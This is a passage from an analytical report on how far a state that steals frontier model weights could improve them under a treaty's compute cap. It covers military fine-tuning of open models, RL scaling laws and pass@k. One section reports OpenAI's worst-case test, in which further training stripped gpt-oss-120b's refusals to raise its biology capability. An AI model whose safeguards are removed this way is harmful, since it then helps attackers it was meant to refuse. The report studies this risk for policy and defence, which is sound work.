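A state that holds a model's weights, unlike one that rents access, can use the model on secret material without sending that material to a foreign company. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on military AI and described how one military unit dealt with this problem (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Researchers in Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit of the People's Liberation Army, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They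 had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. With a stolen model, they could have trained the stronger model in those networks instead of a weaker substitute.

Governments may not have enough good text. Ten billion tokens are about 7.5 billion words, or 15 million pages at 500 words a page. A large military or intelligence service may well hold that many pages, but much of it will be routine correspondence, duplicates and forms. Secrecy rules also keep records in separate compartments, and officials may refuse to pool them because anyone who obtained the trained model might be able to extract parts of the text.

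Supervised fine-tuning also needs examples of the task done well, which many records don't provide. An intelligence file may contain an analyst's forecast without noting whether it came true, and a model trained on such files learns to write like the analysts, including their mistakes. Old records describe equipment and opponents that have since changed. For some tasks, the records barely exist. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, researchers at Georgetown University found that Chinese leaders want decision-making systems partly to make up for their army's limited combat experience. That limited experience also means the army will have few combat records to train on.

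The most promising secret data are probably technical: source code, sensor recordings and equipment tests, where machines produce large volumes and often record the outcome. These would help with narrow tasks but seem unlikely to make a frontier model better at most of what people use it for.

### Military adaptations of open models

Militaries have already adapted models they didn't train. The best-known case is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Two of their three institutions belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military dialogue and question-answering.

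There is little evidence that ChatBIT worked well. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang) reports that its developers claimed it outperformed some models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4. They did not explain how they measured performance or say whether the model was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) is more favourable and describes apparently successful demonstrations in intelligence and mission support. But developers choose their own demonstrations, so these are weaker evidence than an independent comparison with the base model would be.

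ChatBIT was trained on only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, and doubted that it had added much capability. She had an interest in playing down the case, since Meta was under criticism for publishing its weights. Small datasets can also produce large gains, and *s1* and *LIMO* did so with far fewer examples. But those examples brought out mathematics that the model had mostly learned already, and a general model from 2023 probably knew much less about PLA operations.

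The training almost certainly used very little compute. If each record had 1,000 tokens and the training made three passes over the data, it took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the amount that needs approval under the draft. A project this small would fall below any plausible compute threshold.

Later reports show wider use but don't offer much better evidence of quality. Reuters' 2026 review found military researchers using the output of American models to train smaller ones, including a text classifier for monitoring social media. Other teams shrank image models to run on drones. These projects aimed for models small enough to run locally, and they don't show anyone surpassing a frontier model. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, describes PLA requests for companies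 to deploy models by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. The requests are evidence of demand, but they don't establish whether anyone trained the models further.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, according to The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. This widely repeated claim is about speed and does not show whether a commander should trust the analyses.

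All of these cases come from published documents. Armies presumably keep their best systems secret, so the public record may understate what they have achieved. Still, that record gives no good reason to think that fine-tuning a general model on a modest set of military records turns it into an exceptional military one.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers ran the most careful public test of how dangerous a skilled attacker could make such a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that they trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, mainly with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They then compared these versions with other open models and with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose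 weights are not public.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker that closely resembles a thief under a compute cap. It could not train a model of this quality from scratch, but it had expert staff, good training software and at least a million dollars for chip time. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of rated speed, a million dollars buys about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the draft's post-training cap. Their own runs may have used a different amount of compute.

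The further training did not make gpt-oss better than o3 overall. In biology, the model improved substantially and beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests, but it did worse than o3 on the others. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. In cybersecurity, any improvement on the professional-level problems was within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. OpenAI uses "High" to mean a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm.

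Refusal training does not reliably survive further training by someone who holds the weights. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to better use of web search, so much less of it came from new expertise. In cybersecurity, the original model had not refused the test questions, so removing refusals brought no gain. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and additional supervised fine-tuning did not improve its results.

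This is good evidence that a small specialised run adds little to a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning, at least in these two fields. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding the release safe, but it also had better training methods than most attackers would. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialised dataset was small and left out many skills, because experts have to select such material carefully. A state with better records might do better. They also note that additional pre-training, which needs the most data of these methods, could have added knowledge that their reinforcement learning did not. The study leaves that method largely untested.

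## How reinforcement learning from checked answers works and scales

Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning doesn't need a better model or an expert to copy, because the model produces its own training material. The trainer only needs tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. Tasks without an exact check raise other difficulties.

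### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program then checks the result of each attempt, ignoring the reasoning that led to it, and typically gives 1 point if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The raw score is a poor guide to what the model should change. A correct answer teaches little if the model always solves that problem, but a lot if it nearly always fails. The trainer therefore compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same task:

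advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the scores in the group vary. The formula comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train R1.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. The average score is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. With only one success in eight, the advantages would be 2.65 and −0.38, so a rarer success has a stronger effect.

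The training program then adjusts the weights to make every token of a successful rollout more likely and every token of a failed one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This also reinforces any mistakes in a successful rollout. Those mistakes matter less over many rollouts, because good steps appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. Once a token in a successful answer has become about 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote it, that answer no longer pushes the token's probability up. Failed answers likewise stop pushing a token's probability down once it has become about 20% less likely.

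Generating attempts usually takes more chips than training on them. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, 64 of 80 chips generated attempts and 16 updated the weights. Both groups ran at the same time, so an attempt could come from a version of the model up to eight updates older than the one being trained on it.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average of 0. Every advantage is then zero, so the state has used compute on the task without changing the weights. The same happens if all eight succeed.

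More attempts per task make it likelier that a hard task produces at least one success:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 40% |

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200 chip-hours to find the best number of attempts per problem. The best number rose with the compute available and then levelled off. They tried up to 2,048 attempts, but going beyond 512 brought no further benefit. On problems that the original model solved less than about one time in 16, making many attempts helped mainly by finding rare successes. On easier problems, it made the model more consistent.

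Making many attempts at each task uses up a compute allowance quickly. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, the post-training cap covers about 195,000 tasks at 16 attempts each, but only about 6,000 at 512 attempts.

Trainers can reuse tasks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that, with the total amount of training held fixed, repeating each mathematics problem up to 25 times did not noticeably hurt the result. At 100 repetitions the model began to overfit, learning the particular problems at the expense of new ones.

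But a task can stop being useful as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. A strong stolen model would probably solve many public training problems on every attempt, so a thief would need harder ones.

### The curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s studying how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. In most of their runs, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training and, every 100 steps, had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the pass rate, R. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

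R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. B controls how steep the curve is. A run with a high B spends longer near its starting level, then improves quickly and levels off.

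For an illustration, take R0 = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and Cmid = 5,000 chip-hours:

| Chip-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.328 | |
| 5,000 | 0.455 | 0.127 |
| 50,000 | 0.582 | 0.127 |
| 500,000 | 0.607 | 0.025 |

Going from 5,000 to 50,000 hours raises the pass rate by nearly 13 percentage points. The next 450,000 hours add two and a half.

The most important test of the curve was the longest run, which lasted 100,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it predicted the rest closely, with a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. They also fitted a power law, which researchers normally use for pre-training, to the same data. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem, but the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

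For this run, the fitted B was 1.70 and Cmid was 10,909 hours. These values imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second half of the run added about 5% of the possible gain.

### The longest run compared with the cap

The estimate of 6 × 10^21 FLOP for this run assumes the standard batch of 768 rollouts per step, but Khatri and colleagues raised the batch to 2,048, which gives 15 million rollouts over 7,400 steps. Each rollout had up to about 14,000 generated tokens, so the model generated at most 220 billion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the 8N formula. The run therefore used no more than about a seventh of the post-training cap, though it may have been just large enough to need approval. An estimate from the chip-hours would still be too high by a factor of about eight or more.

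The batch size was probably 2,048 rollouts, although one passage of the paper gives it as 2,048 problems. With 16 rollouts per problem, that would mean 32,768 rollouts per step, and the total could reach 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the cap. Standard runs took about 1.5 chip-hours for a step of 768 rollouts, so a step of 32,768 should have taken more than 60 chip-hours, but the longest run averaged under 14 per step.

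A state would want to train a much larger stolen model. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on the same 220 billion tokens would take about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the state would reach the cap less than a third of the way through the run. If the larger model's curve had the same shape, the state would still get about 84% of the possible gain, because the curve rises fastest early on. If the state stayed below 10^22 FLOP to avoid the approval process, it would get only about a tenth of the possible gain, though a recipe designed for short runs would do better.

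This calculation is only a rough guide. Larger models may learn faster, and Khatri and colleagues started from a model that had not yet been through a large reinforcement learning run. A finished frontier model has been through one, so the stolen weights may already contain much of the gain.

### How the recipe moves the ceiling

A training recipe is the set of choices that remain once the trainer has a model, tasks and compute, such as the update rule, the number of rollouts per step and the precision of the arithmetic. Khatri and colleagues found that many of these choices mainly affect how fast a model approaches its performance ceiling, but a few change the ceiling.

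The most striking example was a fix to numerical precision. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train the model on them run different software, which rounds numbers slightly differently. They therefore compute slightly different probabilities for each token, and the update depends on the ratio between these probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If both fits are right, the original version could not have reached 0.61 with any amount of extra compute.

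However, the 0.52 is an extrapolation from a run of only a few thousand chip-hours. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their best choices in one recipe, ScaleRL, removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, though the fix still helped a larger one. The nine-point gain shows how much performance a weak recipe can lose through one overlooked detail, but a good recipe may not depend on that detail.

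The fitted values for several ScaleRL runs show how the ceiling trades off against speed:

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Chip-hours to half the gain (Cmid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Khatri and colleagues estimate the ceiling's margin of error at about 0.02, based on three repeats of the standard run. Longer attempts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by more than that, but the model took over four times as long to make half its gain. A state under a compute cap might therefore prefer a recipe with a lower ceiling, because it would run out of compute before the recipe with the higher ceiling overtook it.

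A bad training recipe can also waste the rest of the compute allowance. One run based on DeepSeek's published method became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours, as more and more attempts ran past the length limit. At the standard batch size, performance usually fell once 10–15% of attempts were cut off at the limit, and it did not recover without intervention.

A thief wouldn't have to rediscover all this. ScaleRL combines methods that other researchers had already published, and Khatri and colleagues describe it in detail in a paper that would remain available after a freeze. A thief may still lack the unpublished part of the developer's recipe, and outsiders don't know how much that part adds.

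Public recipes also may not work on a much larger model. Khatri and colleagues tested an update rule called GSPO, which sometimes caused sudden drops in performance. They could restart the 8-billion-weight model from an earlier checkpoint and continue, but repeated restarts failed with Scout. A thief could have similar trouble with a frontier model and would have to find the cause with limited compute, unless it had also stolen the developer's code and notes.

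### Why a better starting model helps

Scout, an open model from Meta, uses 17 billion weights for each token. Its fitted ceiling of 0.71 was well above the best result for the 8-billion-weight model, and Scout surpassed that model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This is encouraging for a thief who has stolen a strong starting model. But the two models differ in design and pre-training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show which of these raised the ceiling.

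*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* gives a cleaner comparison because its seven models, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, share the same design. They range from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion weights. The 32-billion model led the 72-billion one at first, because a smaller model completes more training steps with the same compute. Under a tight cap, the largest of several stolen models might not be the best one to train.

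Factors other than size also matter. In the same experiments, Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored about 50% on the test problems, compared with about 59% for the Qwen model with 72 billion. Both had gone through the same reinforcement learning, so the gap must come from the models themselves, most likely from what they learned in earlier training.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the effect of pre-training directly. They trained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pre-training error solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. At the highest compute levels, the order of the models by pre-training error almost perfectly matched their order by puzzles solved. Models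 that had seen more pre-training data also improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights, which they trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points during pre-training.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that pre-training compute predicts the best score a model can reach after post-training much more reliably than it predicts the base model's own score.

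This makes theft more valuable under a cap. A state that steals a model trained with 10^26 FLOP gets the weights and probably also gains more from each FLOP of reinforcement learning that the treaty still permits. A state that trained its own model within the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP could use the same recipe and tasks and still end up well behind.

Shen and colleagues also estimated how a developer should divide its compute between the two stages. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a chess model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. The post-training cap is only 0.1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The exact percentages for such small models probably don't apply to frontier models, but they are so far above 0.1% that the cap may well stop a thief while further reinforcement learning would still be worthwhile. How much the thief would lose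 depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer had done before the theft.

### Later tests of the curve

Studies from 2026 support the general shape of the curve but cast doubt on how precisely anyone can locate its ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a log-linear law to each run. Under the log-linear law, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, with no ceiling.

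Over those 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run flattened in line with the S-shaped curve. They also showed mathematically that both formulas can approximate the same learning process over a limited range. So a trainer who sees steady gains in a short run can't tell whether a ceiling is close.

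Shen and colleagues used a log-linear law for most of their results because their runs stopped too early to show a ceiling. The same caution applies to the shorter experiments of Khatri and colleagues, including the one behind the 0.52. It applies much less to the 100,000-hour run, which continued until the gains had nearly ended.

Meta reported in April 2026 that the pass rate of its Muse Spark model grew log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps. This is weak evidence that large models don't reach a ceiling soon, because the result concerns tasks the model was training on and developers have reason to publish their smoothest graphs. It is also little evidence of how the model would do on new tasks.

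The S-shaped curve has also worked outside ordinary mathematics problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies it to theorem proving, with a training system that also creates its own new practice problems. The fitted ceiling moved by only about 1.1% when the researchers left out parts of the data. Even so, they treat the ceiling as an additional measure rather than a replacement for long runs.

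Predictions are less reliable for tasks that differ from the training tasks. In the experiments of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, training on mathematics did little to improve performance on code or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A ceiling of 0.61 on mathematics problems therefore does not limit the model's performance on other tasks, and raising it may not improve that performance.

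Military simulations could be even harder to predict. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied small game-playing agents instead of language models. They could forecast results for up to a hundred times more compute, but only after replacing the average game score, which rose unevenly, with a ranking based on how often one agent outscored another. In one of the two games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. They conclude that there is no reason to expect a scaling law for every reinforcement learning environment. If a state trained a stolen model on a war game, it might learn very little from a few weeks of early results about what the rest of its compute allowance would achieve.

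## What a small run adds to a model that has already had a large one

The reinforcement learning that a finished model has already been through limits what a thief's run can add. On the straight middle part of the S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in total compute adds about the same number of points to the model's score. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP adds as much as going from 10^24 to 10^25, although the second step takes 10,000 times as much compute. What a thief's run adds therefore depends on how its compute compares with the reinforcement learning compute that the developer has already used on the same kind of task:

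gain = s × log10(1 + new compute / old compute)

Here s is the slope, the number of points that a tenfold increase adds.

### Ord's estimate of the slope

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published graphs of the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition against reinforcement learning compute and against the compute used on each problem. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares the two slopes. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in compute per problem raised it from about 20% to 80%. At about 15 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

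Ord checked this against a graph from the launch of o3, the successor to o1. On that graph, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases along the horizontal axis, or 15.5 points for each. OpenAI's presenters did not explain what the axis measured, but Epoch AI concluded that it was most likely reinforcement learning compute. The earliest version on the graph already scored about 25%, whereas a model with 10,000 times less total training than the last version would probably have done very badly.

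Ord also estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about as much as letting the model think three times as long. o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched its scores with roughly a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3 on tests of programming and science. That would fit another tenfold increase, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's training. Longer thinking is useful to a thief because it uses no training compute.

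### Adding 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a state puts its whole post-training allowance, 10^23 FLOP, into one kind of task, and s is 15. If the developer had already used 10^23 FLOP on that kind of task, the new run doubles the total. The logarithm of 2 is 0.30, so the score rises by about 4.5 points. If the developer had used 10^25, the new run adds 1% to the total, and the score rises by about 0.06 points. By Ord's exchange rate, the state could get the same improvement by letting the stolen model think about 0.5% longer. If the developer had used 10^20, the new run multiplies the total by about a thousand, and the score rises by about 45 points.

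In the middle case, a thief who stays under the cap would fall far short of a useful gain. Adding a single point to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP more, or 17 times the cap.

These figures assume that the slope is the same for the thief's model, tasks and recipe as it was for o1 and o3, and that the model stays on the straight part of the curve. A model that already scores 70% can't gain 45 points, and gains shrink near the ceiling, as they did in Khatri and colleagues' longest run. Shen and colleagues also measured smaller slopes on easy chess puzzles that their stronger models had nearly mastered. Even 0.06 points may therefore be an overestimate for a model near its ceiling.

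### How much developers have already used

The clearest public sign of very large reinforcement learning runs comes from the AI company xAI. When it launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, xAI showed a chart comparing the compute used for pre-training and for reinforcement learning. Ord reads the chart as suggesting that the two had become about equal. In *Grok 4* (2025), xAI wrote that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times more compute than before.

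If Grok 4's pre-training and reinforcement learning each took about 10^26 FLOP, a further 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning on the same tasks would add less than a hundredth of a point. The original reinforcement learning could well have used fewer operations than that. xAI didn't say whether the chart counts operations or chip time, and reinforcement learning tends to leave chips idle for longer than pre-training does, so equal chip time would mean fewer operations. But even if it used only a tenth as many, the further 10^23 FLOP would add only 0.06 points.

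xAI's other statements are hard to reconcile. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that Grok 4 had ten times the reinforcement learning compute of Grok 3. According to R&D World, Musk said that training as a whole had grown tenfold between the two models. But if pre-training stayed about the same size, a tenfold increase that brought reinforcement learning up to that size would have less than doubled the total. xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any rival model. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check the claim.

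There appears to be no public estimate of reinforcement learning compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but were probably close. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the leading laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning. A year earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that companies were working to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond, a level that Epoch AI equates with more than 10^26 FLOP.

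A finished model stolen in late 2026 has probably had at least 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The longer developers keep scaling before a freeze, the more a post-training cap fixed at 10^23 FLOP restricts the thief, although the model it can steal also gets better.

### What counts as the same kind of task

How the developer divided its compute among tasks matters more than the total. Suppose it spread 10^25 FLOP evenly over 100 unrelated kinds of tasks, so that each got 10^23. A thief who spent the whole cap on one of them would gain 4.5 points instead of 0.06. A thief gains most in areas where the developer did little training, perhaps because it had no suitable tasks or saw no market.

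Ord gives a reason to expect that reinforcement learning on one kind of task does little for others. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can learn from in each stage of training. Late in pre-training, each token offers about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail check offers at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may be 10,000 tokens or much longer. The 3.1 million attempts that a model with 200 billion active parameters can make under the post-training cap would thus supply less than 400 kilobytes. The same compute spent on ordinary text would supply about 30 gigabytes.

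These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord points out that much of the text on the internet is worth little. He hypothesizes that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on but adds little breadth. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing systems, in which training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another.

Experiments with language models have given more mixed results. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When they added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training set, it also improved at programming. So a fairly small share of new tasks can produce gains in an area where a model has had little training. However, these models had only 12 to 14 billion weights, and a frontier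 developer will rarely have left programming out of a model's training.

Developers are also filling these gaps. xAI says that for Grok 4 it expanded its checkable training tasks from mainly mathematics and code to many more fields. Each field a developer adds before the theft makes the stolen model better but leaves the thief less room to improve it.

### A finished model or an earlier checkpoint

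Under a cap, a thief who starts from a checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning has to use compute to reproduce gains that a finished model already has. This makes the checkpoint a worse starting point than it looks, even though all its gains from reinforcement learning are still to come. If the thief's recipe is as good as the developer's, 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning brings the checkpoint only to the level the developer's model reached after its own first 10^23 FLOP.

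The table compares the two choices for one kind of task. Both columns show the score after the thief's run, relative to the finished model's score on the day of the theft, with s = 15.

| Developer's earlier RL compute on the task | Finished model after 10^23 more FLOP | Checkpoint after 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | +45 points | +45 points |
| 10^22 FLOP | +15.6 | +15 |
| 10^23 FLOP | +4.5 | 0 |
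| 10^24 FLOP | +0.6 | −15 |
| 10^25 FLOP | +0.06 | −30 |

A stolen checkpoint is nearly equal to the finished model if the developer did little training after it. If the developer did a lot, the checkpoint ends up far behind, and the cap prevents the thief from training it enough to catch up. A thief who wanted a strong general model would therefore take the finished one.

The checkpoint may do even worse than the table suggests on the lightly trained tasks, because some of what reinforcement learning teaches is useful across tasks. Ord compared versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from before and after reasoning training. Most of the improvement came from the newer model's ability to make good use of reasoning roughly 30 times as long. A finished model can use this ability on tasks it never trained on, but a checkpoint has to acquire it first, perhaps partly through fine-tuning that takes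 little compute.

The first steps of reinforcement learning also take less compute than later ones, because the model's answers are shorter. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. A state that started from a checkpoint would need only a fraction of the later compute for each early answer, whereas a finished model would produce long answers from the first step.

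A checkpoint could still be the better choice if the developer's later training had damaged an ability the thief wanted, as mathematics training damaged some abilities of the models Cheng and colleagues tested. A thief with both the checkpoint and the finished model could test them to find out. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training would be a poor choice. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, models that began reinforcement learning too early gained little from it, and at small total budgets the additional reinforcement learning did not make up for the weaker start.

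### Objections to the slope

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that Ord had little data for his slope, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of the o1 graphs and he was reading slopes from a handful of points. Ord's November 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, partly answers this objection by reproducing a version of the o1 graphs with relative numbers, which confirm that each axis covers a hundredfold range. The slope doesn't depend on the absolute numbers, which are still missing. But a treaty cap is an absolute amount, so nobody outside OpenAI can say where on the curve a further 10^23 FLOP would fall.

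Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total training cost. It says that better recipes and more varied tasks have probably increased the gain from each tenfold increase in compute since then. It cites the ScaleRL recipe of Khatri and colleagues, which gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as a standard method, though at a much smaller scale.

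Readers of *How well does RL scale* on the discussion site LessWrong raised similar doubts. One commenter, Jacob, expected the slope to improve once developers invested as heavily in training tasks as in compute. Ord had estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training takes a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Jacob's guess implies an increase of between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold, which would make the slope 1.5 to 2 times as steep as Ord's. Ord accepted part of the criticism and suggested that answers getting longer during training could explain much of the poor slope. If answers lengthen steadily with every step, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A trainer could counter this by limiting the length of answers.

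A steeper slope helps a thief very little if the stolen model is already far along the curve. With s at 30, adding 10^23 FLOP to 10^25 yields 0.13 points instead of 0.06. The result depends much more on the shape of the curve than on its slope, and the evidence for the shape is somewhat better. Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic saw gains proportional to the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of tasks, not only mathematics contests. His company sells such models, and he gave no figures.

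Another LessWrong commenter objected that Ord had missed the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let models do tasks that an earlier model could not do however long it reasoned. Ord agreed that it does this but maintained that most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning. The objection is fair in that a gain of 0.06 points in an average score could in principle include one valuable new ability, but the formula gives no reason to expect one when the new run is 1% the size of the old one.

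A better training method is a more serious problem for the argument. If the thief's method needs only a sixth as much compute as the developer's to reach the same score, which is the saving xAI claims for Grok 4, then 10^23 FLOP has the same effect as 6 × 10^23 FLOP with the developer's method. Adding that to the original 10^25 FLOP raises the score by about 0.4 points. To gain 4.5 points, the thief would need a method 100 times as efficient as the developer's.

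The thief would need a smaller advantage if the developer's recipe had stopped improving the model before the compute ran out, because much of the 10^25 FLOP would then have added nothing. A recipe with a higher ceiling could make the same weights improve quickly again, and 10^23 FLOP might then achieve a good deal. Khatri and colleagues' fix for rounding errors suggests that such improvements exist, at least for recipes with flaws that the developer hasn't noticed.

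## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent at problems it already solved occasionally. In the second case, a stolen model can already produce every solution that further training could bring out, so a thief could make it more reliable but could not extend the range of problems it can solve.

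### Pass@k

Researchers try to tell these cases apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a whole test is the average over its problems. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have the model make n attempts at each problem and count the c correct ones:

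estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures.

A model that succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning could raise its success rate to 80% without the model finding any new solutions. The user would then need 1.25 attempts on average instead of 50, and would no longer have to find one good answer among dozens of bad ones. If nobody can check the answers, only the trained model is of much use for this task.

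Training can even raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. For example, a model might solve each of two test problems 2% of the time. If training lifts its success rate to 80% on one problem and cuts it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, while pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that something like this happens in practice. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly using trained versions that other teams had released. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures.

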